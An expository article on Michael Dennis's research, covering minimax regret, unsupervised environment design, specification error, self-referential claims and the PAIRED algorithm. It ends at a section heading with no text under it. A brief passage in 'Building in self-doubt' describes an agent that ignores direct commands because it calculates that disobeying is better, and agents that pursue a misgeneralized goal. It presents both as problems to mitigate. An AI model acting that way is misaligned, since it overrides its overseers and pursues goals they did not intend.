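# Michael Dennis on minimax regret, environment design and alignment

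## Underspecified environments and three rules for choosing training tasks

Michael Dennis, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's Open-Endedness team, studies how to pose a training problem for an AI system when nobody can describe every part of the problem. Dennis wrote a doctoral thesis, *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims* (Dennis, 2023), under the computer scientist Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, and has since worked on Genie 1 and Genie 2, DeepMind models that generate interactive virtual worlds. According to *Michael Dennis*, a profile on the website of the AI safety research fellowship MATS, Dennis is currently interested in safe and controllable "open-ended" systems, meaning systems that keep producing new problems and discoveries. In January 2026, Dennis gave a talk on programs that set tasks for other programs to solve, which UCL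 ELLIS announced as *Open-Ended Discovery via Setter-Solver Games* (2026).

Most of this work builds on the proposal that a designer should specify the parts of a training environment that are easy to describe and let an explicit decision rule determine the rest. Dennis has most often defended minimax regret as that rule. The main alternatives are random sampling and plain worst-case training.

### An environment with parts left open

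In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions based on what it has observed. Its return in one run, or episode, is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards usually counting for less: U = Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at time t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Much of the training happens in simulation because trial and error costs less there than in the physical world. But Jaques and Dennis (2021) write in *PAIRED* that an agent learns what its designers built into the simulator and then tends to do badly on tasks that are even slightly different. A difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use is called distribution shift.

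*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the designer's difficulty with a warehouse robot. A team wants to train the robot in simulation to pick objects out of a bin. The team can describe the objects well enough, but it does not know how they will typically lie, which ones will be stacked on which, or what rare jumbles will turn up in a real warehouse. Ordinary practice would still require the team to choose a probability distribution over arrangements, and the robot may never train on the arrangements that distribution leaves out.

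A fully described task has a standard mathematical form, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of sets of states S, actions A and observations O, a transition function (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), an observation function (what the agent sees of a state), a reward function and a discount factor. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only part of the state, as a camera over a bin shows only the top of the pile.

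To this Dennis and colleagues add a single ingredient, a set Θ of free parameters, and let the transition function depend on it:

𝒯 : S × A × Θ → Δ(S)

Here Δ(S) is the set of probability distributions over states. The result is an underspecified POMDP, or UPOMDP, which becomes an ordinary POMDP once its free parameters are set. In a maze, the parameters might be the positions of the walls and the goal, and one complete setting of them is one layout. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, call a complete setting a level, and the term has remained in use. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, compare the UPOMDP to a level editor. In their version, the parameters can determine the starting state and the reward function as well as the transitions, and their maze has more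 than 169 parameters.

The original definition allows the parameters to take a new value at every time step, so a "setting" is really a sequence of values. This suits one of the examples in the 2020 paper, a simulated robot that has to cope with extra forces applied from moment to moment. Mazes don't need this, and later papers mostly leave it out. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, which Dennis co-authored, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) let one value of θ stand for one level. More recently, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) returned to choosing parameters during the episode in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. Their method builds each part of a maze only when the agent is about to see it, which makes it easier to work out which building decisions made the maze hard. In what follows, a level is fixed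 for the whole episode.

Something still has to choose the levels. Dennis and colleagues represent that choice by an environment policy, a function

Λ : Π → Δ(Θᵀ)

where Π is the set of policies open to the agent and Θᵀ the set of parameter sequences of length T. Despite its name an environment policy does not act inside the environment. It takes the agent's current policy as input and returns a distribution over levels on which to train that policy further. Training starts from a random policy, generates levels for it, trains it on them, and repeats until the policy stops changing or the computing budget runs out. Unsupervised environment design, UED for short, is the problem of choosing Λ well. Dennis and colleagues concede that it may be a needless one where the designer has an accurate model of the conditions of use, as in many games, or can easily list the cases that matter.

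### Three old rules for decisions under ignorance

Decision theorists speak of a decision under ignorance when someone must choose an act whose outcome depends on an unknown state of the world, and no probabilities are available. The designer of an underspecified environment is in this position, with policies as the acts and levels as the states. Dennis and colleagues pair three ways of generating training levels with three classical rules for such decisions, using a classification that the mathematician John Milnor drew up in 1954. In the formulas, U(π, θ) is the return of policy π in level θ, V(θ) is the best return that any policy achieves in that level, and N is the number of levels.

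| How the levels are chosen | Decision rule | What the chosen policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Insufficient reason (Laplace) | maximizes (1/N) Σ U(π, θ), summed over all θ |
| Worst-case adversary | Maximin (Wald) | maximizes the minimum over θ of U(π, θ) |
| Regret-maximizing adversary | Minimax regret (Savage) | minimizes the maximum over θ of V(θ) − U(π, θ) |

Domain randomization draws levels from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the agent can already do. The distribution is usually uniform, following Laplace's principle that cases should be treated as equally likely when there is no reason to think one likelier than another. But the instructive levels may be rare. Blocks scattered at random over a grid seldom line up into walls, and Jaques and Dennis describe an agent that trained on many such grids but could not find the goal in a simple four-room layout.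 Random sampling could have produced that layout, but was very unlikely to. Mead and colleagues give a clearer example, a maze with a door and a key. In most random layouts the agent can ignore both and walk to the goal. Only a small fraction put the door across the only route, so an agent can train for a long time with little need to learn what the key is for.

More recent papers describe the choice of levels as a game between a student and a teacher. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats domain randomization as the special case of this game in which the teacher's payoff is constant, as Jiang and colleagues had done earlier. A constant payoff gives the teacher no reason to prefer one way of choosing levels over another, so the uniform distribution is an additional assumption.

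A worst-case adversary is a second learning program whose reward is the negative of the agent's return. Its environment policy puts all the probability on the level where the agent's current policy does worst. The machine-learning literature calls this "minimax" training, but "maximin", the name for Wald's rule, is less easily confused with minimax regret. The rule makes sense when every level is winnable. If the adversary can wall off the goal, it will, because no level gives a lower return than an impossible one, and the agent then has nothing to learn from.

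Savage's rule compares the agent's return in a level with the best return achievable there. The difference is the regret:

Regret(π, θ) = V(θ) − U(π, θ)

Regret is small in an impossible level, because even the best policy does badly there, and in a level the agent has already mastered. It is highest in levels that some policy can solve but the agent does not. However, V(θ) is usually unknown, so a training method has to estimate it. PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, does so with a second agent.

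### Where the rules part company

Two payoff tables in the appendix of the 2020 paper show how the three rules differ. Returns from 75 to 100 count as success, and returns from −1 to 0 count as failure. The right-hand columns show the quantity each rule uses.

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Lowest return | Average return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 49.5 | 1 |

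Level 2 could be a maze with the goal walled off. Policy A stays still and scores 0 in both levels. Policy B searches for the goal, finds it in level 1, and scores −1 in level 2, where the search cannot succeed. Maximin selects A because its worst score is 0, compared with −1 for B. Minimax regret selects B, as almost any designer would, since B's maximum regret is 1 and A's is 100. The uniform average also selects B, so the example counts against maximin only.

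The other table has five levels:

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| F | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

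Here A might be a slow route that always gets there, and its five rivals shortcuts, each of which comes to a dead end in one level. A uniform average prefers any of the rivals, at 80, to A at 75. Minimax regret picks A, whose largest regret is 25 against 100 for each rival. (Maximin agrees with it here.)

No fixed distribution over these levels, uniform or not, makes A the best policy. If level i has probability pᵢ, the rival that fails there earns 100(1 − pᵢ) on average. The five rivals' averages add up to 400 whatever the probabilities, so at least one rival earns 80 or more, while A still earns 75. This is the reason for letting Λ depend on π. An environment policy can then give each rival the one level it fails.

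Environment policies can express nearly any decision rule. Say that one policy totally dominates another when its worst return in any level is higher than the other's best return in any level. Dennis and colleagues prove that, for deterministic policies in a finite UPOMDP, some environment policy reproduces a given ranking of policies exactly when the ranking never puts a totally dominated policy above the one that dominates it and treats two policies as equal if both earn the same certain return. An environment policy reproduces a ranking if ordering the policies by expected return, each on its own distribution Λ(π), gives that ranking. These conditions are so weak that the theorem gives no reason to prefer minimax regret in particular. It does show that choosing training levels and choosing a rule for decisions under ignorance are mathematically close to the same problem.

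The translation takes some care for minimax regret, because sending each policy to the level where its regret is largest and comparing the returns can pick the wrong policy. In the two-level table, A would earn 0 in its worst-regret level and B would earn −1 in its own, so A would wrongly win. Dennis and colleagues instead give each policy a baseline distribution, chosen so that all policies still in contention earn the same return C. They then shift probability between the baseline and the policy's highest-regret level. Let v be the policy's return in that level minus C, and let c be minus its largest regret, suitably rescaled. Giving the level an extra probability of c/v makes the expected return C + (c/v)·v, or C + c, so the policy with the highest expected return is the one with the smallest maximum regret.

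### When minimax regret guarantees success

In both tables, the minimax regret policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Dennis and colleagues prove that this is true whenever two conditions hold.

Minimax regret chooses a policy that succeeds in every level where any policy succeeds, if two conditions hold. First, every return must be either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and the gap between the classes, S_min − F_max, must be wider than the range of returns within either class. Second, a single policy that succeeds in all those levels must exist.

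The proof compares a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible with any policy that fails in some solvable level. The first policy's regret is at most S_max − S_min in a solvable level and at most F_max − F_min in an unsolvable one. Both are smaller than the gap, so its maximum regret is too. The second policy earns at most F_max in the solvable level it fails, where some other policy earns at least S_min. Its regret there is at least the gap, so it cannot minimize maximum regret.

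Minimax regret can choose a policy that fails a solvable level if the condition on rewards isn't met. Suppose policy A scores 75 in each of two levels, while policy B scores 160 in one and 0 in the other, and no other policy is available. Successful scores range from 75 to 160, a spread of 85, which is larger than the gap of 75 between failure and the lowest success. A's largest regret is 85 and B's is 75, so minimax regret picks B, even though A solves both levels. A large bonus for speed could unintentionally create this problem in a real reward function.

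Beukman and colleagues give an example in which the condition on policies fails. An agent stands in a T-shaped corridor. The goal is at the end of the left arm in one level and the right arm in the other, and the agent cannot tell from what it sees which level it is in. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong arm. Each level can be solved, but no policy reliably solves both. An agent that always turns left has a regret of 0 in one level and 2 in the other. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected return is 0 in both levels and its largest regret falls to 1, which is the figure Beukman and colleagues give.

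The coin toss introduces randomness into the policy, which the success theorem does not address. The theorem's proof divides policies into those that fail in a level and those that do not, but a policy that acts partly at random can do either. Beukman and colleagues allow such policies and define regret by expected return, as later work usually does.

Allowing randomized policies can change which policy minimizes maximum regret, as a calculation that Dennis and colleagues do not make shows. Suppose an agent in the five-level table picks one of the five rivals at random, with equal probability, at the start of each episode. In every level four of the rivals earn 100 and one earns 0, so the agent's expected return is 80 and its expected regret is 20, which is lower than A's 25. No policy can have a lower maximum regret. When the levels are equally likely, no policy averages more than 80, so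 none has an average regret below 20, and the maximum regret is never less than the average. With randomized policies allowed, the minimax regret policy is therefore not A, which always succeeds, but a mixture that fails in one episode out of five in every level, even though the rewards are well separated.

The error is in inferring a large regret from failure. A policy that always fails in a solvable level loses at least the whole gap, but one that fails a fifth of the time loses only a fifth as much on average, and faster successes can make up for that loss. Applying the theorem to expected returns instead of the outcomes of single episodes does not help. Tossing a coin between B and C gives an expected return of 50 in level 1, which is neither a success nor a failure, so the condition on rewards no longer holds.

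A weaker guarantee still holds for randomized policies. If a policy fails in some solvable level with probability ε, its expected regret there is at least ε times the gap. A policy that succeeds in every solvable level has a maximum regret no greater than the wider of the two ranges, so for a minimax-regret policy ε is at most that range divided by the gap. For the five-level table, this bound is 25/75, or 1/3, and the actual failure probability is 1/5. The theorem's condition makes the bound less than one, so a minimax-regret policy solves every solvable level at least some of the time.

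This affects how to read later statements of the result. Mead and colleagues write that, under the 2020 reward conditions, a student at a Nash equilibrium with its teacher, where neither can do better by changing its own strategy alone, must be capable of solving all solvable levels. In the five-level game, a student at equilibrium never settles on A, because A is not the best reply to any distribution of levels. It plays the mixture, which solves each level four times in five, so it is "capable" of solving every level but not reliably. Randomized policies also occur in practice. Mead and colleagues describe their own student's policy as stochastic and use this randomness to get more varied levels.

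A designer who wants minimax regret to select A can still get that result by penalizing failure more heavily. If a dead end gives a reward of −f instead of 0, the mixture's expected regret rises to (100 + f)/5, which exceeds A's regret of 25 once f is greater than 25. The required penalty grows with the number of levels. With a hundred levels, and a hundred rivals that each fail in one of them, the mixture fails once in a hundred episodes, so the reward for failure would have to be below −2,400 for minimax regret to select the policy that never fails.

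## Why Dennis treats robustness as a form of specification

A designer who raises the penalty for failure until minimax regret selects the right policy is changing the written problem, not the learning algorithm. Dennis's thesis is about how to specify problems. It defines an explicit problem specification as a formal statement of a task so complete that only computation remains, such as a POMDP, a simulator, or a loss function with its dataset. Dennis argues that computer scientists could take the specification for granted while computation was the bottleneck. By 2022, when the thesis was nearly finished, hardware, algorithms and data had improved so quickly that Dennis expected researchers to solve almost any useful problem soon after someone wrote it down. Writing down the right problem had become the harder part, because ideas such as fairness, privacy and safety are hard to define formally.

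*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), a paper on how language models can go wrong, counts the environment, the reward and the training algorithm as parts of a specification. Dennis also includes the decision rule. On this view, a designer who asks for good worst-case performance or low regret is describing the problem, just as one who writes a reward function is.

### A lossy message

Dennis compares a specification to a JPEG image. The encoder throws away fine detail that people hardly notice, and the decoder fills the gaps with something that looks similar. A designer likewise has to leave out most of the world and rely on the solver to fill in the rest. The specification is good if the policy the solver returns works on the real problem, even if the specification is incomplete or partly false. Dennis therefore wants algorithms built around the specifications that people can write accurately,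 just as engineers build fighter jets around the instructions a pilot can give. They could design a jet that is faster and more agile than any now flying, but no pilot could react quickly enough to control it.

George Box said that all models are wrong, and Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Together they suggest that every specification is wrong and that solving a wrong one goes badly, which makes good specification look hopeless. Dennis treats Goodhart's law as a tendency that good design can resist, as a bridge resists gravity. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues, less hopefully, that a gap between the formal objective and the developer's real goal is inevitable, and that bounding the error in the objective does not bound the error in the goal. Both accept that specifications are always wrong, so the useful question is how much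 harm a particular mistake does.

### What a wrong specification costs

In Dennis's model, the designer knows the true distribution over worlds but cannot hand it to the solver directly. The designer picks a specification P from those available, and the solver returns a policy π_P. Let U(π) be the expected return of a policy under the true distribution, and π\* the policy for which it is highest. The specification error is what the designer loses by writing down P:

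SE(P) = U(π\*) − U(π_P)

To divide this loss into two parts, Dennis treats P as a list of claims, each of which gives a value to some feature of the world. Suppose someone corrects every false value in the list and adds nothing. Let π_c be the policy that the solver returns for the corrected list. Then:

Misspecification error = U(π_c) − U(π_P)

Underspecification error = U(π\*) − U(π_c)

Misspecification error is the loss caused by false information, and underspecification error is the loss caused by omitting useful information. Their sum is the specification error.

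A small game, adapted from one in the thesis, shows both. The world is in one of two states. A correct guess scores 10, a wrong guess scores 0, and a safe option always scores 8. The agent guesses only if it gives one state a probability above 0.8, and it assumes even odds if the designer writes nothing.

| True probability of state 1 | Designer writes | Agent's choice | Expected return | Best possible | Error |
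|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | guess state 1 | 6 | 8 | 2 (misspecification) |
| 0.6 | nothing | safe option | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.95 | nothing | safe option | 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 (underspecification) |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | guess state 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |

The false number in the last row is harmless because it leads to the same choice as the true one. Omissions can be just as harmless. Dennis describes a car whose brakes fail on a hill that ends in a cliff. The driver can steer into a wall after 200 metres or another after 800. Nobody has told the driver how fast the car is going or how well it protects its passengers, but the car is gaining speed, so the nearer wall is the better choice whatever the car's current speed and level of protection.

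The value of a claim also depends on what else the specification contains. Suppose an agent takes a test of two true-or-false questions and earns 10 points if it gets at least one right. Guessing both earns 7.5 on average. Knowing one answer raises this to 10, and knowing the other adds nothing. If the agent must get both right, guessing earns 2.5 on average, knowing one answer earns 5 and knowing both earns 10, so the second answer adds twice as much as the first. A designer therefore cannot judge each fact's importance separately.

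Similar omissions cause problems for current AI agents. *LHAW* (2026) removes pieces of information from the descriptions of long tasks and scores each piece for how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it. Its categories of missing information come from failures on 33 tasks. When the description did not say what output the user expected, agents produced work that was correct under some interpretation but did not meet the user's needs. When the description left out context, they made systematically wrong assumptions.

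Dennis concludes that specifying more can eventually make the outcome worse. His argument uses a series of independent guessing games like the one above, with varying payoffs. The designer can write down the probabilities for some of them, but with random errors. A sensible designer starts with the games where the information is valuable and a small error is harmless. Later additions bring less benefit and more risk, until the total error starts to rise.

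The game in the table shows how this happens. Suppose the designer's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the true probability is 0.95, writing it down reduces the expected loss from 1.5 to about 0.4. If it is 0.6, writing it down raises the expected loss from 0 to about 0.6. The designer should specify the probability in the first case and leave it out in the second. This result assumes that the solver treats every number as exact. A solver with an accurate model of the designer's errors could discount unreliable numbers, so an extra number would not lower its expected return.

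### Asking for the worst case

If detail is risky, a short request that leads to good behaviour is valuable, and Dennis argues that asking for robustness can be such a request. The alternative is the Bayesian approach, in which the designer gives the agent a probability distribution over worlds and the agent maximizes its expected return. In chess, that requires a model of the opponent. Any simple model plays imperfectly, so an agent that prepares for it does not have to play very well. Asking for the policy that does best against the hardest possible opponent requires no such model, and the resulting policy also works against weaker players. Dennis concludes that a Bayesian designer may do best to build a non-Bayesian agent.

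The chess example is informal and depends on what counts as a simple model. The thesis ignores limits on computation, and without them a few lines of code can describe a perfect opponent that searches every continuation and plays the best move. An agent that finds its best reply to this opponent in every position will play worst-case chess, even though its specification is Bayesian. Worst-case play also has a drawback if perfect play leads to a draw, because it ranks all moves that preserve the draw equally, including those that give a weak opponent no chance to make a mistake.

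In Dennis's second example, a car breaks down near a junkyard on the way to an important event. The driver has time to try only one repair, but can pay a mechanic instead. A working engine is worth 25 and the mechanic costs 5, so paying guarantees a net value of 20, and a repair is worth trying only if it is at least 80% likely to work. There are six possible faults, each with its own repair. The driver is 90% sure that there is water in the fuel. The actual fault is that the timing is off, which the driver gives a probability of only 0.00005.

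A friend who knows this could tell the driver that there is no water in the fuel, but the driver would then be 90% sure that the air intake is blocked. With the probabilities Dennis chose, the friend has to rule out four faults in turn before the driver pays the mechanic. Saying "you will be unable to fix the engine" is quicker. Dennis formalizes this as the claim that whichever repair the driver picks, even after taking the claim into account, will have at most a 50% chance of working. Each repair is then worth at most 12.5, so the driver pays the mechanic.

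Dennis calls this a self-referential claim, meaning a claim about how the agent's own policy will perform in the world. Formally, it is the set of policy-world pairs for which the claim is true. Maximin corresponds to the claim that "the world is one of the worst for your policy", and minimax regret to the claim that the policy is likely to incur high loss. An ordinary Bayesian agent can derive such claims from its other beliefs, but a designer has no direct way to give it one.

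Dennis writes in the thesis's abstract that a worst-case specification is "practically unavoidable" in this kind of case. The third chapter illustrates that view but does not prove it, since its theorems concern when self-referential claims are consistent and when two interpretations of them agree. In the engine model, an ordinary Bayesian belief would be enough. If the driver gives each of the six faults a probability of 1/6, every repair is worth about 4.2, so the driver pays the mechanic.

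A simple falsehood, that nobody can fix the engine with the tools at hand, would also work. Dennis rejects it because it is untrue, but by the thesis's own standard, a specification is good if it serves the designer. Correcting the falsehood would send the driver back to the fuel, for a return of 0 instead of 20, so the falsehood has a misspecification error of −20. The example does support the weaker conclusion that "You will be unable to fix the engine" stays short and true however many faults an engine can have, and that the speaker does not need to know what they are.

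### Two ways to read the claim

A self-referential claim does not settle what would happen if the agent chose differently. Dennis illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player earns 0. Suppose someone tells the agent that its opponent will play the same strategy as it does.

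On what Dennis calls the agent-referential reading, the claim would still hold if the agent changed its strategy. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1, so the agent cooperates. This makes sense if the opponent runs an exact copy of the agent's program. On the strategy-referential reading, the claim is only about the strategy the agent actually plays. For example, the opponent's move might already be written on a chalkboard and happen to match the agent's. Changing strategy would not change the move on the board, so defecting earns 1 more whatever that move is, and the agent defects.

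The agent-referential reading resembles evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for, while the strategy-referential reading resembles causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause. Philosophers usually distinguish the two theories using strange cases, such as identical twins or near-perfect predictors, but Dennis points out that self-referential claims raise the same issue in everyday life. The driver's plans had nothing to do with the engine fault, but once the driver accepts that the chosen repair will probably fail, choosing a repair becomes evidence about the fault.

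The strategy-referential reading is circular because the belief and the policy depend on each other. Dennis proves that a matching pair of belief and policy exists under two conditions. For every policy there must be some world in which the claim is true, and the claim must remain true in the limit of any sequence of cases in which it holds. An agent may still fail to reach that pair. If the driver already plans to pay the mechanic, "you will not fix the engine yourself" is true whatever the fault is, so it gives the driver no information about the fault. The original 90% confidence then leads the driver back to the fuel.

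The agent-referential reading avoids this circle, and Dennis prefers it when both readings lead to the same behaviour. Another theorem shows that, under the same two conditions, the agent-referential choice is also consistent with the strategy-referential reading, unless the claim makes an inferior policy look better by pairing it with a more favourable world. The claim about a matching opponent makes cooperation look better in this way.

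### Decision rules as choices of worlds

On the agent-referential reading, an agent has a separate distribution over worlds for each policy it might choose. The environment policy in the 2020 paper has the same form, so Dennis and colleagues' theorem about which rankings an environment policy can reproduce covers a very wide range of self-referential beliefs as well as training methods.

The proof starts with the lowest-ranked policy and works up. By changing the distribution for one policy, Dennis and colleagues can give that policy any expected return between its worst and its best. Suppose policy A earns between 0 and 10 and policy B between 5 and 20. To rank A above B, they can choose levels for each policy so that A averages 9 and B averages 6. They couldn't do this if A never earned more than 4, because B would then totally dominate it.

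The theorem as stated misses one kind of tie. If A earns at most 5 and B always earns exactly 5, the conditions on total domination and equal certain returns both allow A to be ranked above B, even though no distribution gives A more than 5. Treating such ties as domination fixes this. Dennis and colleagues handle these ties separately when they construct the environment policy for minimax regret.

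An ordinary Bayesian agent maximizes expected return using the same distribution for every policy. A robust agent can also maximize expected return, as long as the distribution can change with the policy.

In the previous section, minimax regret needed a baseline distribution to fit this form. The strategy-referential reading removes that need if "high loss" means the highest possible regret. For a fixed distribution over worlds, the best achievable return doesn't depend on what the agent does, so maximizing return also minimizes regret. A policy that is a best reply to the worlds where its own regret is highest is therefore a minimax regret policy, though it may be a randomized one.

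### Would a better prior do?

A Bayesian can object that robustness is only a stopgap, and that a designer who is unsure about some feature of the world should give the agent a prior, a probability distribution that expresses the uncertainty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) applies this approach even to uncertainty about which program to write. A designer may know exactly how an environment behaves and still be unsure, before writing the code, which program would reproduce it. The paper calls this "specification uncertainty" and represents it with a probability distribution.

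Dennis replies that the designer has to write down the prior too. Any prior simple enough to write may be wrong in an important way, and an adequate one may require an impractical amount of detail. The designer also cannot work out which details matter by calculating how much a Bayesian agent would gain from each, because that calculation needs a prior too.

Statisticians call the priors that support minimax regret least favourable. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) analyses them for a choice between two treatments after an experiment. Each such prior puts all its probability on states where the rule's regret is highest. Someone who held it would be certain of the exact size of the difference between the treatments, and that size would change with the number of observations. These priors are useful in proofs but would be strange as actual beliefs about a medicine.

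Even the right prior may not produce the right policy. In the five-level table of the previous section, the least favourable prior is uniform. A Bayesian agent with that prior is indifferent among the five shortcuts, so it may always choose the same one and fail completely in one level. Dennis describes a similar "stubborn" agent, which believes that a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and always guesses the same value. Maximin requires random guessing, which the agent's belief allows but does not require.

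According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree that nobody should choose an option when another is at least as good in every state and better in some, but they disagree about how to choose among the remaining options. The main candidates are expected value under a prior, maximin and minimax regret. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out an argument for minimax regret, which is that an option's maximum regret shows how far it can fall short of the best choice in any state.

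Designers could use specification error to test which rule for handling missing information loses least. Dennis leaves that comparison to future work. The thesis's analysis takes the solver's rule as given, and its worked example of specifying too much assumes uniform guessing. The success theorem gives only a partial answer, for tasks where success and failure are clearly separated.

The choice of rule can matter a great deal. Suppose a gamble pays 10 in one state and 0 in the other, a safe option always pays 1, and the designer leaves out the probabilities. If the agent must choose one option outright, maximin takes the safe option, while minimax regret and uniform guessing take the gamble. If the gamble is 95% likely to pay 10, the designer loses 8.5 on average under maximin and nothing under the other rules. If it is only 5% likely to, the designer loses nothing under maximin and 0.5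 on average under the others.

The thesis also models only the designer's interests, which Dennis describes as a simplification to make before considering communities and societies. A bank's loan-screening system could therefore have no specification error and still treat applicants unfairly, if the unfairness did not harm the bank's interests. MATS lists the study of problem specifications among the foundational problems in Dennis's current work.

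### Building in self-doubt

Dennis suggests two uses of self-referential claims in AI safety, where it is often easier to notice a failure than to fix its cause. The first is for an agent that is too confident in its reward function and may ignore a direct command because it calculates that disobeying is better. A designer could give it the belief "I am unlikely to be correct when I ignore direct commands" without finding the error in the reward function. The second is for goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. The designer could give the agent the belief that it has probably learned the wrong goal where training left the goal ambiguous.

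Researchers often treat goal misgeneralization as separate from specification problems. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), whose subtitle says that correct specifications "aren't enough", distinguishes it from cases in which the designer's feedback is wrong and classes it as a robustness problem. The disagreement is partly about words, since the paper uses "specification" for the feedback an agent receives in training. If the term also covers the training levels and the decision rule, then levels that fail to distinguish the intended goal from another one leave part of the problem underspecified, and asking for robustness is a way to deal with that.

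Dennis presents neither suggestion as a full solution, because someone would still have to build a system that acts on such beliefs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) later approached the problem of ambiguous goals through the choice of training levels, without giving the agent an explicit belief about itself.

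## Training an agent by minimax regret and testing it in new environments

Training an agent by minimax regret requires finding levels where the agent's regret is high, which is hard because the best achievable return is usually unknown. In a small maze, a program can calculate this return from the shortest path to the goal. Elsewhere, it would have to train a separate agent to perfection in every candidate level. A 2022 method called FARR does this, and *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out how demanding this becomes when training takes many interactions with the environment.

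### PAIRED

PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, replaces the perfect agent with a second learner. The protagonist is the agent the designer wants to train. The antagonist is another agent, on the same side as an adversary that builds the levels. One round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary sets the free parameters, for example by placing the goal and walls of a maze one at a time.
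2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the finished level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. A reinforcement-learning update changes all three. The adversary and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

In some maze experiments, Dennis and colleagues gave the two agents the environment's ordinary reward instead of regret, and the agents learned to solve longer mazes. The researchers suspect that regret is too noisy a signal, because it varies with the other agent's luck.

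The adversary gets no reward from a maze that neither agent can solve, since both score 0, or from one that both solve equally fast. It has to find mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not, and the easiest of these give it the most reward. In the maze experiments, an agent that reaches the goal at step M, out of at most T, scores 1 − 0.9M/T. If T is 250, the antagonist scores 0.964 in a maze that takes 10 steps and 0.64 in one that takes 100. While the protagonist fails at both, the adversary gets more reward from the short maze. Once the protagonist can solve short mazes, the adversary gets reward only from longer ones, so the difficulty rises with the protagonist's skill.

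### What the equilibrium results guarantee

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist plays a minimax regret policy if the three programs are in Nash equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist could not raise the regret even by changing the level and the antagonist's policy together while the protagonist's policy stays fixed. The proof treats the adversary and antagonist as a single player, which turns the contest into a two-player zero-sum game, and then applies the classical minimax theorem.

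Without the joint condition, an equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so its estimated regret at equilibrium is at most zero. If some other level gave positive regret, the adversary would switch to it.

That can be a very weak guarantee. Suppose both agents stand still and the adversary walls off the goal. Neither agent can do better in that level, and the adversary cannot do better by changing the level, because both agents would fail in any level. The three are in equilibrium although the protagonist has learned nothing. The joint condition excludes this case, since the adversary and antagonist could do better by switching together to an open maze and a policy that solves it.

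Training may not reach any equilibrium. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025), Monette, Letcher and colleagues note that the 2020 analysis treats the game as a table of payoffs for a finite list of policies, while PAIRED adjusts the weights of neural networks. The resulting problem is neither convex for the agent nor concave for the adversary, and they think PAIRED is unlikely to converge.

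### The tests of 2020

The mazes in the 2020 experiments were 15 by 15 grids with a wall around the edge, which left 169 free squares. The adversary placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks, and the agent saw only a 5 by 5 patch of the grid. Dennis and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and then, without further training, ran every agent ten times in each of several test layouts. These were the success rates in the two hardest:

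| Layout | PAIRED | Worst-case training | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The 18% is nine successes in fifty runs, from only five trained agents. Dennis and colleagues had also chosen the training settings by testing agents on other layouts, including a different maze and a different labyrinth. But they chose settings for the other two methods in the same way, and those methods almost never succeeded.

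The other experiment used a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The adversary applied extra torques to its joints, and the limit on these torques rose over 300 training iterations from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength. At that limit, the worst-case adversary could make hopping impossible, and it held the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary gained only from torques that the antagonist could handle. When Dennis and colleagues varied the robot's mass and friction, the robot trained with PAIRED did better.

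PAIRED's results depended heavily on how the adversary built its mazes. In another version, the adversary chose what to put in each square of the grid, one square at a time. It could build every maze that the original could, and more, but the agents learned to solve paths of only about 2 steps, down from about 15. Dennis and colleagues suggest that an untrained adversary working this way produces mostly impossible mazes. The agents would then learn nothing, and regret would stay at zero and give the adversary no signal to learn from, much as in the useless equilibrium above. With PAIRED, the designer doesn't have to choose a distribution over levels, but still has to choose a way of building levels that often produces solvable ones when the adversary acts at random.

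### Replaying and editing levels

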